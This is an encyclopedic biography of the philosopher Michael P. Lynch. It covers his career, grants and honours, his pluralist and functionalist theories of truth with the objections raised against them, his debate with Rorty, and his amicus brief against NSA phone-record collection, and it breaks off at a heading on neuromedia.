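# Michael P. Lynch: Career, Books and Public Work

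## Education, university posts, grants and honours

Michael Patrick Lynch (born 1966) is an American philosopher who teaches at the University of Connecticut (UConn). He studies what makes a claim true, whether the same thing makes claims true in physics, ethics and politics, and why people, especially citizens of a democracy, should care whether their beliefs are true. His later work also examines how politics and digital technology affect knowledge.

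Four terms come up throughout that work. Epistemology is the study of what knowledge is and how people can have it. Correspondence is the view that a claim is true when it matches the world. Coherence is how well a claim fits with, and is supported by, a body of other claims. Deflationism is the view that truth has no hidden nature, so calling a claim true is little more than asserting it.

### Degrees and posts

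Lynch's 2024 curriculum vitae lists a BA in philosophy, summa cum laude, from the State University of New York at Albany in 1990 and a PhD from Syracuse University in 1995. An Encyclopedia.com entry, *Lynch, Michael P. 1966–*, also lists a master's degree from Syracuse in 1992.

Lynch's dissertation, *On the True and the Real* (1995), defends both metaphysical pluralism and the objectivity of truth, which seem incompatible. Metaphysical pluralism holds that every proposition and every fact is relative to a conceptual scheme, meaning a way of dividing the world into objects. The world may contain a single substance on one scheme and several on another, and neither answer refutes the other because each holds only relative to its own scheme. Lynch argued that the concept of truth consists only of a truism: the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*. For example, the proposition that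 Syracuse is in New York is true if and only if Syracuse is in New York. This formula doesn't mention what anyone believes or can justify, so truth stays objective, and it doesn't require that there be only one correct way to divide up the world. He went on to argue that pluralism is consistent even with the more demanding correspondence theory. On his view, rival descriptions of the world can be equally true, while some views are still simply false. The PhilArchive entry for the dissertation names no supervisor.

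Lynch's first job was at the University of Mississippi, where he was an assistant professor from 1995 to 2000. He won a prize there for teaching first-year students and designed the honours college's first-year curriculum. He then spent four years at Connecticut College, chairing its philosophy department in his final year. The University of Connecticut hired him as an associate professor in 2004 and promoted him to full professor in 2007. He was also a visiting fellow in Scotland, at the Arché research centre in St Andrews (2002, 2006 and 2008) and the Northern Institute of Philosophy in Aberdeen (2010 to 2013). According to his CV, he has supervised twelve completed doctoral dissertations. Three of those students, Junyeol Kim, Nathan Kellen and Jeremy Wyatt, later edited the second edition of his anthology *The Nature of Truth* with him.

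He now holds two titles above that of professor. In April 2019 UConn's governing board made him a Board of Trustees Distinguished Professor, one of three that year. *Humanists, Engineer named 2019 Distinguished Professors* (2019), an article on the university's news site, UConn Today, describes the title as UConn's highest academic honour. Under the current rules, given in the University of Connecticut's *Board of Trustees Distinguished Professor*, a colleague or an administrator must nominate the candidate, who must be a tenured professor with at least ten years at UConn. The nomination gives one page each to research, teaching and public service. A committee reviews the candidates in two stages, reading up to six letters of reference for each finalist, and the trustees confer the title. Winners receive $2,500 for professional expenses, for one year only, but keep the title for as long as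 they work at UConn, according to the UConn Department of Anthropology's *Richard A. Wilson named Board of Trustees Distinguished Professor* (2021). The title's value comes from its scarcity, as the trustees have chosen between two and six people a year from the whole university since 2000. Lynch was the fourth philosopher to receive it, after Ruth Millikan, Joel Kupperman and Jc Beall, according to the UConn Department of Philosophy's *Michael Lynch* (2019).

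The second title, Provost Professor of the Humanities, dates from 2023. It is less clear how UConn awards it. The name suggests that the provost, the university's chief academic officer, chooses the recipient. Lynch had reported to the provost for the previous nine years as head of the Humanities Institute.

### The Humanities Institute and the New England Humanities Consortium

UConn founded its Humanities Institute in 2001 to give research fellowships to its own staff and students and to scholars from elsewhere. Lynch was a fellow there in 2006–07 and its director from 2014 to 2023. In the University of Connecticut's *Humanities Institute Director Appointment*, the provost, Anne D'Alleva, announced that Anna Mae Duane, a professor of English, would take over on 23 August 2023. Some UConn pages are out of date. A biography on the institute's site still lists Lynch as director, but it also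 describes him as working on a book about arrogance in politics that came out in 2019.

Lynch says that as director he doubled the institute's annual budget, tripled its space, expanded the fellowships and brought in more private donations. *UConn Today* confirmed in 2019 that the space had grown, without saying by how much, and reported that fellowship applications from outside the university had doubled. The budget figure comes only from Lynch. A 2022 brochure from the UConn Humanities Institute lists 269 fellowships since 2001, many of them from before he became director. It also lists seven major initiatives and $8.3 million in grants from inside and outside UConn.

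One of those initiatives was the New England Humanities Consortium, through which humanities centres in the region share money and projects. Lynch was its founding director from 2018 to 2021, and UConn was its hub. UConn Today's *UConn to Lead New England Humanities Consortium* reported that it began with eleven colleges and universities, including Amherst, Colby, Dartmouth and Northeastern. By the time of the CV it had fourteen. It gave small research grants to teams that spanned institutions or disciplines. Thirty people received them in 2020, and the UConn Humanities Institute's *Three UConn Faculty Awarded NEHC Seed Grants* describes one of the projects, a study of migrant labour and tobacco growing. The Consortium's largest undertaking was the Faculty of Color Working Group. Academics of colour at the member institutions created and led the group to provide mentoring, a community and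 protected research time.

### Grants

Lynch's CV lists five grants totaling $8.125 million.

| Year in CV | Funder | Sum in CV | Purpose | Lynch's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | UConn (Academic Vision award) | $1 million | Public Discourse Project | Principal investigator |
| 2016 | John Templeton Foundation | $6 million | Intellectual humility and public discourse | Principal investigator |
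| 2019 | Andrew W. Mellon Foundation | $100,000 | New England Humanities Consortium | Principal investigator |
| 2019 | Henry Luce Foundation | $275,000 | "Seeing Truth" exhibition | Co-principal investigator |
| 2020 | Andrew W. Mellon Foundation | $750,000 | Faculty of Color Working Group | Principal investigator |

The CV's Templeton figure is a little high. UConn Today's *$5.75 Million Grant to Focus on Improving Public Discourse* (2016) reported the exact sum when the grant came through, and the project's own site repeated it that September. UConn's student newspaper, The Daily Campus (2016), reported nearly $6 million, and the CV seems to round up in the same way. With the exact sum, the total is $7.875 million.

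*UConn Today* itself had switched to the round number by 2019, when it called the grant "reportedly" the largest American humanities grant to a single investigator. Its 2016 announcement had more cautiously described the grant as the largest for the humanities in UConn's history and one of the largest in the country. The announcement also named a second investigator, the historian Brendan Kane, who was the institute's associate director.

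Other sources mostly confirm the smaller awards on Lynch's CV, with some differences in detail. The Mellon Foundation's entry for its larger grant, *University of Connecticut*, lists $750,000 over 36 months from June 2020. The UConn Humanities Institute dates the earlier $100,000 grant to 2018, while the CV dates it to 2019. The Luce Foundation grant supported an exhibition on how art and science make knowledge, held at UConn's art museum in collaboration with the American Museum of Natural History. The grant's principal investigator was the art historian Alexis Boylan, according to the UConn Humanities Institute's *UCHI Awarded Luce Foundation Grant for "Seeing Truth"*, which is consistent with the lesser role that Lynch claims.

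About six-sevenths of the funding went to one project, Humility and Conviction in Public Life, which ran from 2015 to 2020 and studied how people can hold strong convictions and still argue with open minds. The Templeton grant and $1 million from UConn paid for it. Lynch argued in 2016 that researchers had learned a good deal about how bias and dogma affect the way people judge one another, and that plenty of organisations were trying to get divided communities to talk, but that the two groups rarely worked together. The project was meant to get them to do so.

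Humility and Conviction in Public Life opened in Washington in September 2016, two months before a presidential election, with a public forum for politicians, journalists, academics and non-profit leaders. About a third of the Templeton money, $2 million, went to ten interdisciplinary teams, whose work would take them into newsrooms, classrooms and Congress, according to the UConn Humanities Institute's *10 Projects, 1 Audacious Goal*. The project also brought visiting fellows to UConn from universities, the media and non-profits, and ran summer institutes where high-school teachers learned to include intellectual humility in their lessons. Anyone could take its free online course on self-examination and public life. In Hartford, the state capital, it worked with public institutions and community groups to practise "humble dialogue" on divisive issues. UConn's and the John Templeton Foundation's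 accounts of the project describe its aims and activities but include no measure of whether participants argued any better afterwards.

The project gave more than one definition of intellectual humility. Its website defines it as awareness of one's own cognitive limits and biases, together with responsiveness to evidence. A fuller definition, which *Nature* quoted in 2023 and UConn Today reproduces in its profile of Lynch, has three parts: admitting the limits of one's own mind, recognising how much of one's knowledge comes from other people, and caring little about "intellectual domination" or some kinds of social status.

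A gifted debater might know her own biases and follow the evidence, but care mainly about winning and never credit the people she learned from. She would meet the short definition of humility but not the longer one, under which humility partly concerns how a person relates to other people. Lynch stressed this to *Nature*, saying that a humble person does not expect to climb a mountain of knowledge alone. Neither definition requires anyone to hold weaker opinions, which matters because the project's name includes "conviction".

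### Honours

Lynch's most prominent prize is the George Orwell Award, which the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), an American professional association, gives each year for honesty and clarity in public language. He won it in 2019 for *Know-it-All Society*, his book on arrogance in politics. The first winner, in 1975, was David Wise, for a book on government lying, and later winners include Noam Chomsky and Seymour Hersh (NCTE, 2025). In its citation, published in *George Orwell Award Previous Recipients*, NCTE commends Lynch for looking past speakers at podiums to how people talk and listen to one another every day.

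The CV also lists a 2013 award for opinion journalism from the public philosophy committee of the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States. The committee runs a contest for the best op-eds by philosophers and honours up to five pieces at a time, as the American Philosophical Association (2021) explained when announcing a later round. The UConn Department of Philosophy reported in February 2014 that Lynch was one of the winners. However, *Recent APA Prize Winners Announced*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, does not list him among the five winners of the 2013 contest. The association presented those prizes at a 2014 meeting, so Lynch most likely won the previous round.

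According to his CV, Lynch held a fellowship from the US National Endowment for the Humanities in 2009–10. In 2011 he won the research prize of UConn's College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, which some UConn biographies call a medal and others an award.

Lynch was also president of the Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology, which had given him its Griffith Award in 1998 for a paper on the relativity of facts. His CV dates the presidency to 2013 but the presidential address, "Reason and Democracy", to February 2012. The society's 2012 meeting took place on 22–24 March, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *2012 Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology Meeting* (2011), whereas the 2013 meeting in Austin opened on 28 February, according to PhilEvents' *Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology (SSPP) One Hundred and Fifth Annual Meeting*. The University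 of Missouri–St. Louis (2013) reported that members elected Berit Brogaard president at the Austin meeting, which fits a handover from Lynch. The address was therefore almost certainly given in 2013, not 2012.

Lynch's earlier books received smaller honours. *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named *Truth in Context* an outstanding book in 1999, and *ForeWord* magazine gave *True to Life* its gold medal for philosophy in 2005. Lynch's CV also lists an honourable mention in the 2012 PROSE awards, which American publishers give to scholarly books. It does not name the book, but it was probably *In Praise of Reason*, the only monograph he published that year.

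## The theory of truth and the case for its value, 1998 to 2009

### Counting objects

Like his dissertation, Lynch's first book, *Truth in Context* (1998), argues that facts are relative to a conceptual scheme but truth is still objective. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a well-known illustration of the first claim. Ignoring the air and the atoms, most people would say that a bag of three marbles holds three objects. Some logicians, however, treat any combination of objects as a further object, so they would count seven: the three single marbles, three pairs and the trio.

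Nobody can settle the matter by looking in the bag again, since both parties already agree where every marble is. If they mean different things by "object", they don't really disagree, and nothing interesting follows about facts. If they mean the same thing, they contradict each other and one of them must be wrong. Lynch argued for a third option, in which both parties start from a thin, shared concept of an object and extend it in different directions. They have enough in common to be discussing the same subject, but the question of how many objects there are has no answer until somebody extends the concept.

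Truth stays objective on this view because only the content of a claim depends on the scheme. Someone who counts in the ordinary way and gets four is wrong, however sincere she is and however many people agree with her. A sceptic may doubt that this leaves much relativity. Each party can accept the other's total once they know the rule behind it, so "three by one rule, seven by the other" looks like a fact that holds for everyone.

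The pluralism of 1998 concerns facts. Within a few years Lynch was defending a pluralism about truth itself, which is a separate thesis.

### The job of truth

Truth pluralism is the view that claims about different subjects can be true in different ways. It appeals because each traditional theory of truth is plausible for some subjects and not for others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* explains. Correspondence seems right for claims about spruce trees, but it is hard to say what a true claim about cruelty would match. Coherence seems more plausible for claims about cruelty than for claims about spruce trees. In *Three Forms of Pluralism about Truth* (2008), Lynch called this the scope problem and described two standard responses. Some philosophers keep their favourite theory and deny that the claims it doesn't fit are true at all. Others turn to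 deflationism and give up looking for a nature of truth. Lynch proposed pluralism as a third response.

Lynch gives coherence a role in truth only for certain subjects, such as morality and law, so some reference works are mistaken in describing him as a coherence theorist. A coherence theorist holds that coherence makes every true claim true, and Lynch attacked that theory in *True to Life* (2004). He imagined someone who believes that God exists and is never wrong, that God wrote the Bible, and that the Bible says God exists and is never wrong. These beliefs support one another perfectly and may be true, but their coherence doesn't make them true.

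His own theory, functionalism about truth, starts from the idea that people can know what a thing does without knowing how it does it. In a 2001 paper, "A Functionalist Theory of Truth", he collected commonplaces that define truth's job. They include the truism from his dissertation, that the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*. Others are that any proposition can be negated and that a proposition can be justified without being true, or true without being justified. He then replaced "true" and its relatives with placeholders, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* recounts, turning the list into a description of truth's job. Any property that meets the description for a given subject is a way of being true in that subject.

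Lynch borrowed the method from the philosophy of mind. Functionalists about the mind define pain by its causal role: injury produces it, and it makes the sufferer wince and avoid the source. Firing nerve fibres may play that role in humans and something quite different may play it in an octopus, but both would be in pain. Truth's role concerns what follows from what and what people ought to believe, rather than cause and effect.

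By *Truth as One and Many* (2009) the list had changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four truisms:

- **Objectivity:** a belief is true if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be.
- **Warrant independence:** a belief can be true without good support, and can have good support without being true.
- **Norm of belief:** it is correct, at least on the face of it, to believe a proposition if and only if it is true.
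- **End of inquiry:** people who inquire into something do well to aim at true beliefs about it, unless other considerations outweigh this.

The belief that there is a book on the table corresponds to the world when the thing it refers to has the feature it attributes. The believer's concepts refer to books and tables because books and tables affect her senses. If the belief corresponds, things are as she takes them to be, whether or not she has good evidence. It is then correct for her to hold the belief, and an inquirer would do well to reach it. So correspondence meets all four conditions for claims about ordinary physical objects.

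Moral wrongness doesn't affect anyone's senses in that way, so Lynch looked for a different property that could make moral claims true. Coherence alone would violate the second truism, because a belief can fit everything a person now thinks and still be false. He adapted an idea from Crispin Wright, the British philosopher who revived truth pluralism in 1992. Wright calls a claim superassertible when some obtainable body of information justifies it and no addition to or improvement of that information would undo the justification. In Lynch's version, coherence must last in the same way, so "Cruelty is wrong" is true if it would still fit with a body of moral and other beliefs however much people improved that body. Lynch later built his account of political truth, concordance, on a similar idea.

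Gila Sher (2005), in *Functional Pluralism*, agreed with most of *True to Life* but used Lynch's Bible example against him. She argued that if coherence is too permissive to be truth, it is too permissive to play the role of truth in any subject, including ethics. The 2009 book partly answers her objection by requiring coherence to last. But this helps only if new information can come from outside the system, since a believer who lets nothing count against scripture could keep her four beliefs for ever.

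Sher also doubted Lynch's best example of truth as coherence, which was law. Lynch argued that a legal claim is true because it fits the body of law, since there is no concrete object, "The Law", for it to match. Sher replied that people make tables as well as laws, and claims about tables are model cases of correspondence. On some theories of law, legal truth depends only on what a legislature enacted, which is an ordinary historical fact. The objection doesn't refute pluralism, but it removes one of its clearest examples, so the case for pluralism depends more on morality.

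### From realizing truth to manifesting it

In his papers of 2001 and 2004, Lynch said that correspondence and coherence "realize" truth, as nerve fibres realize pain. On this view, truth itself was the second-order property of having some property that fills the role of truth. By 2008 he had found three faults in this view, which he explained in *Three Forms*.

Realization is normally a contingent matter. A piece of metal serves as a corkscrew only because of what corks are like and how nature works, and people find out that it does by trying it. No experiment could show that lasting coherence is a way of being true. The second-order property also seemed to explain nothing. If a traveller arrives because her beliefs about the road correspond to the facts, it adds little to say that they also have a property that plays truth's role. The third and most damaging fault was that the second-order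 property did not fit Lynch's own description of that role. Truth is supposed to be a goal of inquiry, but nobody inquires in order to have beliefs with *the property of having a property* that is a goal of inquiry.

Lynch rejected the alternative of dropping the second-order property and identifying truth with whatever property plays its role in each subject. He took this to be Wright's position, though Wright rejects that reading. On this view, "true" would work like "the colour of the sky at noon", a single description that picks out different colours in different places. Lynch objected that truths would then have no real property in common, which is nearly what deflationists believe.

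Lynch's solution in 2009 was that truth is the property that essentially has the features described in the truisms, and that correspondence and coherence manifest it. One property manifests another when anyone could work out, without experiment, that its features include the other's essential features. The closest comparison is with colours. Being red is part of being scarlet, which anyone can work out without experiment, and the dependence runs one way because a red thing may be crimson instead. Similarly, being true is part of what it is for a belief about a table to correspond to the table. The comparison is inexact because a patch of paint cannot be both scarlet and crimson, whereas Lynch's definition doesn't rule out one claim manifesting truth in two ways.

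Wright made the sharpest objection to this version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Lynch is right, then being manifested by correspondence and superassertibility is surely essential to truth. But correspondence can manifest truth only if it has all of truth's essential features, so correspondence and superassertibility would have to manifest correspondence, which makes no sense. Lynch published a reply in 2012. The obvious defence is to count only the truisms as essential and treat the rest as facts *about* truth. That blocks the argument, but it means that the existence of several ways of being true is not part of truth's essence.

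### What does a valid argument preserve?

The standard objection to truth pluralism concerns arguments that mix subjects. Christine Tappolet raised it in 1997 with an example about wet, funny cats. Lynch used a weightier one:

1. If you jail a person without charge, you have violated his rights.
2. This person has been jailed without charge.
3. Therefore, this person's rights have been violated.

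The first and third lines are moral claims, while the second is a physical claim that a man is locked in a cell. The argument is valid, and logicians usually define a valid argument as one that preserves truth, so that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But suppose that the first premise is true by coherence and the second by correspondence. The conclusion isn't true by correspondence, and the second premise isn't true by coherence. If "true" just means one thing for physical claims and another for moral ones, the argument depends on an ambiguity and preserves nothing.

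Lynch answers that the argument preserves truth. All three of its lines have the single property that the truisms describe, and they differ only in how they come to have it. Similarly, a scarlet coat and a crimson coat are both red, and an argument about red coats needn't mention the shades. For compound claims such as "he is in a cell and his rights have been violated", Lynch used the textbook method of applying his theory to the simplest claims first and then making the truth of the compound depend on the truth of its parts.

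This succeeds against the objection as Tappolet posed it, since validity needs one property on every line and Lynch supplies one. It gives less support to functionalism than it might seem to, because a deflationist can also use a single, thin notion of truth to explain why the argument is valid. Sher also asked how the correspondence of the second premise can help to guarantee the *coherence* of the conclusion. Lynch credits logical structure alone, and she complained that this is a deflationist's answer from someone who rejects deflationism. He could give a better answer. If the coherent body of moral belief must also include the relevant facts, anyone who accepts the moral rule and the fact about the cell cannot deny the conclusion without contradicting herself. The conclusion then coheres with that body of belief because it follows from premises that are both part of it.

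Sher's other objection is harder to answer. Lynch sorted simple claims into subjects by the concepts in them and held that no simple claim belongs to two subjects. Her counterexample was "causing pain is bad", which combines a physical, a mental and a moral concept. The premise about the prisoner isn't purely physical either, because being held "without charge" is a legal condition. If ordinary claims mix subjects, Lynch needs a rule for deciding which kind of truth each has, and the list of truisms doesn't provide one.

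### Mathematics and the paradoxes

A reviewer who admired *Truth as One and Many* thought its main weakness was its treatment of mathematics. Lynch's sketch of correspondence relies on objects that affect the senses, so it covers claims about tables but not claims about numbers, and it hardly covers the claim that a tyre contains nitrogen. The book does not propose a property that could play the role of truth in mathematics, and the most likely candidate is some form of coherence.

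However, coherence requires consistency, which is itself a mathematical matter. If "there are infinitely many primes" is true because it coheres with the standard axioms of arithmetic, those axioms must be consistent. If the claim that they are consistent is also true by coherence, it must cohere with some stronger system, such as set theory, whose consistency raises the same question. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the regress never ends. Lynch had argued that a system of beliefs can't certify its own coherence, and for ethics he could appeal to facts outside ethics. There seem to be no facts outside mathematics that could play this role, unless numbers are, after all, objects that mathematical claims can correspond to.

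The same problem raises the semantic paradoxes, which Lynch had openly set aside. The best known is the liar, the sentence "this sentence is not true," which is not true if it is true, and true if it is not. The paradox needs little more than the principle that a claim is true if and only if things are as claimed, and Lynch derives a version of that principle from his truisms. Alfred Tarski used similar reasoning to prove that no consistent system with ordinary logic and enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. The reviewer pointed out that a completed functionalist theory would define truth for mathematics, so it could not itself be part of mathematics. It would need a richer language, whose truths would need a theory in a richer language still. Logicians have accepted such a hierarchy since Tarski, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which all truths share one property.

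The reviewer and Sher independently suggested similar repairs. Both would locate the pluralism in how words and concepts apply to things, rather than in whole claims. "The acceleration due to gravity is 9.8 metres per second per second" could then be true partly because of how physical concepts apply and partly because of how numbers do. This would also help with "causing pain is bad". But Lynch would have to give up coherence as a way of being true, since only whole claims can cohere.

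### Why truth matters

In *True to Life*, Lynch asked why anyone should care about truth. He wrote the book for a wider audience and started with three reasons for cynicism: truth is out of reach, truth is relative, and falsehood is often more useful. In response, he argued that truth is objective, that it is good, that it is a worthy aim of inquiry, and that it is worth caring about for its own sake.

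Lynch argued for objectivity from a premise most people will accept, that there are things nobody will ever know and things people wrongly think they know. Anyone who accepts this already distinguishes what is true from what people believe. Spalding quotes the passage stating this premise in *True to Life*, a review of the book.

The other three claims build on one another, as the blog post *Truth in Ethics* (2005) explains. A belief is correct if and only if what is believed is true. So if a proposition is true, it is good to believe it, other things being equal. Lynch held that true belief is good in itself, not merely useful. He concluded that truth is a *normative* property, one that bears on what people ought to think, and that no purely descriptive account can capture it. Here he relied on G. E. Moore's "open question" argument. For any descriptive property, such as standing in a certain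 causal relation to the world, one can grant that a belief has it and still sensibly ask whether the belief is correct.

The qualification "other things being equal" answers the easy counterexamples. Counting the blades of grass in a garden isn't worth the time, and some truths are cruel to learn, but Lynch can say that true beliefs about such things still have some value, which other considerations outweigh. But the first step of the argument is weaker than it looks. A chess move can be correct by the rules without being good in any wider sense, and a critic may hold that the same is true of a correct belief.

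Lynch also appealed to what people lose when they stop caring about truth. In *True to Life* he warned that cynics about truth will be unable "to act with integrity, to live authentically". A person of integrity stands up for what she thinks is right, and she can hardly do so if she doesn't care whether it *is* right. This argument explains why truth matters to someone's life better than the chain does, but it shows the value of caring about truth more directly than the value of each true belief.

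### The dispute with Rorty

Richard Rorty, a leading American pragmatist, reviewed *True to Life* in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2005. He had long rejected one of its central claims, that inquiry aims at truth. In 2000 he argued that you can't aim at something unless you could recognise it when you had it. On his view, people can never be certain that a belief is true, only that nobody at present still objects to it. He concluded that inquirers should aim at agreement, and he didn't see what anyone would do differently if they added truth to their goals. He drew a political moral in the slogan that if people take care of freedom, truth will take care of itself.

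In *Truth and Freedom*, written for a journal issue devoted to Rorty, Lynch first replied that agreement is no easier to recognise than truth, since finding out whether *everyone* accepts even a dull claim is a large task. He then distinguished the point of a practice from the steps people take towards it. Nobody can simply decide to have true beliefs, so inquirers look for evidence, which they want because it tends to lead to truth. Otherwise they would have no reason to prefer evidence to whatever silences an opponent.

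Rorty had accepted one such use of "true", which he called cautionary. In this use, saying that a well-supported belief may not be true warns that some future audience may object to it. Lynch asked why anyone should care about those objections, and the natural answer is that some of them may be *right*. I think this is his best reply, because it starts from a use that Rorty accepted and shows that Rorty needed truth to explain it.

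People sometimes disagree about which methods to trust, as when a creationist relies on scripture over science for the age of the earth. Lynch conceded that neither side can defend its most basic methods without using them, and that a circular defence won't persuade anyone who doubts them. He argued that the remaining reasons for favouring a method are practical and democratic. If people had to choose methods for a society without knowing their place in it or which methods would turn out to be reliable, they would favour observation and experiment, because anyone can use and check them, over secret knowledge open to a few. Lynch concluded that political values support standards of knowledge here, so Rorty was "at least half-right".

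In *Truth over Democracy or Democracy over Truth?* (2024), Lynch took up Rorty's challenge to say what difference truth makes as a goal. He imagined the "Twitbookians", who make only those political claims that suit their allies. They talk constantly about facts and evidence and sincerely think they follow them. Lynch argued that they can change their politics but can't make progress, since they have no standard beyond their side's approval. They also don't treat opponents as equals who can weigh reasons.

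The parable shows that a politics indifferent to truth would be a poor one, but whether it refutes Rorty is less clear. He wanted people to be honest and to keep listening to a wider range of others, and the Twitbookians do neither. To refute him, Lynch needs his earlier point about future objections, that people have reason to seek out critics because the critics may be right.

In *On Truth in Politics* (2025), Lynch answered Rorty's slogan, writing that "Truth can't take care of itself" when conspiracy theories and denialism run rampant. *Michael Patrick Lynch Warns* (Shaliakhina, 2026) reports his view that the world has changed enough to require rethinking Rorty's optimism. Shaliakhina herself suggests that Rorty belonged to a time before social media, AI and "alternative facts". The dates roughly support her, since Rorty died in 2007, when Facebook was three years old. But Rorty claimed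 only that truth would take care of itself if we took care of freedom. A defender could reply that we fail to do so when platforms reward conformity.

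## Writing for general readers on reason, privacy, the internet and AI

Lynch has argued in newspapers and magazines since the early 2000s that truth is worth valuing. His CV lists "Truth Matters" in *The Boston Globe* in 2002 and a 2004 cover article, "Who Cares about Truth?", in *The Chronicle Review*, a magazine of ideas for American academics. From October 2011 his main outlet was The Stone, a series of essays by philosophers in *The New York Times*. The CV lists twelve pieces for the *Times* up to 2019, nine of them in The Stone.

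Lynch published some of the essays while he was working on a book on the same subject, and in others he returned to the subject when it was in the news.

| Subject | Essays | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Reasons for Reasons" (*New York Times*, October 2011); "Vote for Reason" (*New York Times*, September 2012) | *In Praise of Reason* (2012) |
| Privacy and the internet | "Privacy and the Self" (*New York Times*, June 2013); "The Philosophy of Privacy" (*The Guardian*, May 2015); "Teaching in the Time of Google" (*Chronicle Review*, April 2016) | *The Internet of Us* (2016) |
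| Arrogance and conviction | "Teaching Humility in the Age of Arrogance" (*Chronicle Review*, June 2017); "Do We Really Understand Fake News?" (*New York Times*, September 2019) | *Know-it-All Society* (2019) |
| Truth in politics | "The Value of Truth" (*Boston Review*, March 2021); "Has Meta's Fact-Checking Exit Put Truth at Risk?" (*Psychology Today*, 2025) | *On Truth in Politics* (2025) |

### Defending reason without arguing in a circle

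According to New Books Network, *In Praise of Reason* came out when people were rejecting the scientific evidence on evolution, climate change and vaccines when it didn't suit their opinions. In the book, Lynch defended observation, deduction and induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. Reviewing the book, Whitcomb lists three challenges Lynch set out to answer: that nobody can defend these methods without arguing in a circle, that truth is a poor thing to aim at, and that reasons have little effect on what people believe.

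It is easy to argue in a circle when defending a basic method of forming beliefs. Most people would defend induction by saying that it has worked so far, which is itself an inductive argument. They would defend eyesight by mentioning the times it turned out to be right, which they know about partly by looking. A creationist's trust in scripture is circular in the same way.

One popular reply is that a method gives people knowledge as long as it is reliable, whether or not they can prove it. Lynch (2009), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, allowed that this may answer a sceptic who doubts that anyone knows anything. But it doesn't help two people who trust different methods, since each can say his own method is the reliable one.

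Lynch's solution, which he also used against Rorty, was to imagine people choosing methods for a whole society without knowing which will prove reliable. He kept working on the problem of circularity after the book. William Alston, a philosopher at Syracuse, thought that circular arguments can justify a belief but was still uneasy about them, and Lynch and Silva (2016) argued that he was right to be uneasy.

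The physicist Alan Sokal, famous for placing a hoax article in a cultural-studies journal, objected that the problem was less deep than Lynch thought. The two debated it in *The New York Times* in March 2012, and Man Without Qualities' *In Praise of Reason* called the exchange "a most civil dialogue". Sokal pointed out that creationists accept the ordinary standards of evidence whenever they cross a road or sit on a jury. He argued that they add only one principle, that a particular book is never wrong, and that others can ask them why they make an exception for that book.

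This narrows the disagreement, but the two sides still have to decide which principle takes priority when scripture and geology conflict, and neither can settle that without relying on its own ranking. Lynch's imagined choice has a similar weakness. A believer who sets aside her trust in scripture to take part has already given up the point in dispute. Lynch can reply that she shares schools and courts with people who trust other scriptures, so she also gains from a neutral standard. That is a good argument about what schools should teach, but it gives her no reason to change her mind about the age of the earth.

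Lynch argued that reason and emotion work together, so evidence that feelings shape people's judgements doesn't show that reasons have no effect. One reviewer, in *In Praise of Reason* (2013), enjoyed the book despite being the kind of sceptic about reason that Lynch was writing against.

### The mind-reader and the phone records

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, sued. Lynch published "Privacy and the Self" that month. In September he filed an amicus brief, a submission to a court by someone who is not a party to the case, according to UConn Today's *Philosopher Joins ACLU in Phone Records Monitoring Suit* (2013).

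In *Brief of Michael P. Lynch as Amicus Curiae*, Lynch (2013) started from the privacy of thought. He wrote that information is private to the extent that a person controls access to it. Following Descartes and Locke, he held that people have "privileged access" to their own minds in two senses. They know their thoughts from the inside, and they can often decide whether to share them. This access is part of what makes someone a separate person.

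He then asked the court to imagine a telepath who reads all your thoughts, conscious and unconscious, and whom you cannot keep out. One kind of harm lies in the consequences, since the telepath could use what he learns to steer you, and you would start to censor yourself if you found out. Lynch argued that the NSA's programme could do similar damage, because whistleblowers would hesitate to come forward and patients might avoid calling their doctors. He cited Groklaw, a technology blog that had shut down a few weeks earlier because its founder feared surveillance of her email.

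The other harm occurs even if the telepath does nothing and you never find out. Controlling access to your thoughts is part of having a mind of your own, so he wrongs you by taking that control away. Over time, he may come to see you as a thing whose reactions he can predict rather than as someone who directs her own life. The philosopher Peter Strawson called this the "objective attitude", which people take towards something they want to understand and control. Prisons adopt it openly, and Lynch argued that a government that tracks everyone's calls adopts it implicitly towards people whom nobody suspects of a crime. He thought a democracy owes its citizens more respect than that.

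The government had argued that it used individual records only as part of a wider analysis. Lynch replied that the NSA had already broken its own rules, and he compared its store of data to an unfenced swimming pool, which people find hard to stay out of. He seems to have reused the image in the title of a 2014 essay for The Stone, "Privacy and the Pool of Information".

The government also argued that callers give up their privacy when they let the phone company have their records. Lynch answered with the case of a woman who confides a medical worry to her brother. If he tells their parents, he violates her privacy, even if he reveals only when and where she saw her doctor. Lynch also quoted an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, which helped found American privacy law. They wrote that if a man sends a dozen letters, nobody may publish even a list of them, which would be the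 equivalent of the NSA's phone records.

The brief is strongest on the second of these points. Its weakness is the step from the telepath to the phone records, because a telepath learns everything and a call log shows only who rang whom, when and for how long. Lynch relied on an expert witness, the computer scientist Edward Felten, to show that the pattern of someone's calls can reveal much of their content, which makes the two cases more alike. But if privacy is simply control over information, a neighbour who notices when you leave for work also takes some of that control, and hardly anyone would call that an affront to dignity. Lynch needs to say how much a watcher must learn before the watching becomes such an affront.

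The district court ruled for the government on 27 December 2013. Another federal judge had just ruled against the NSA, and FromDC2Iowa's *Judge Leon* (2013) notes that the two decisions conflicted over *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case in which the Supreme Court held that callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial. Lynch's brief answers the reasoning behind *Smith* but never mentions the case, which made the brief less useful to a judge who had to follow *Smith*. On 7 May 2015 an appeals court found that Congress had never authorised the programme and left the constitutional question open. *The Guardian* published "The Philosophy of Privacy: Why Surveillance Reduces us to Objects" the same day.

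### Neuromedia

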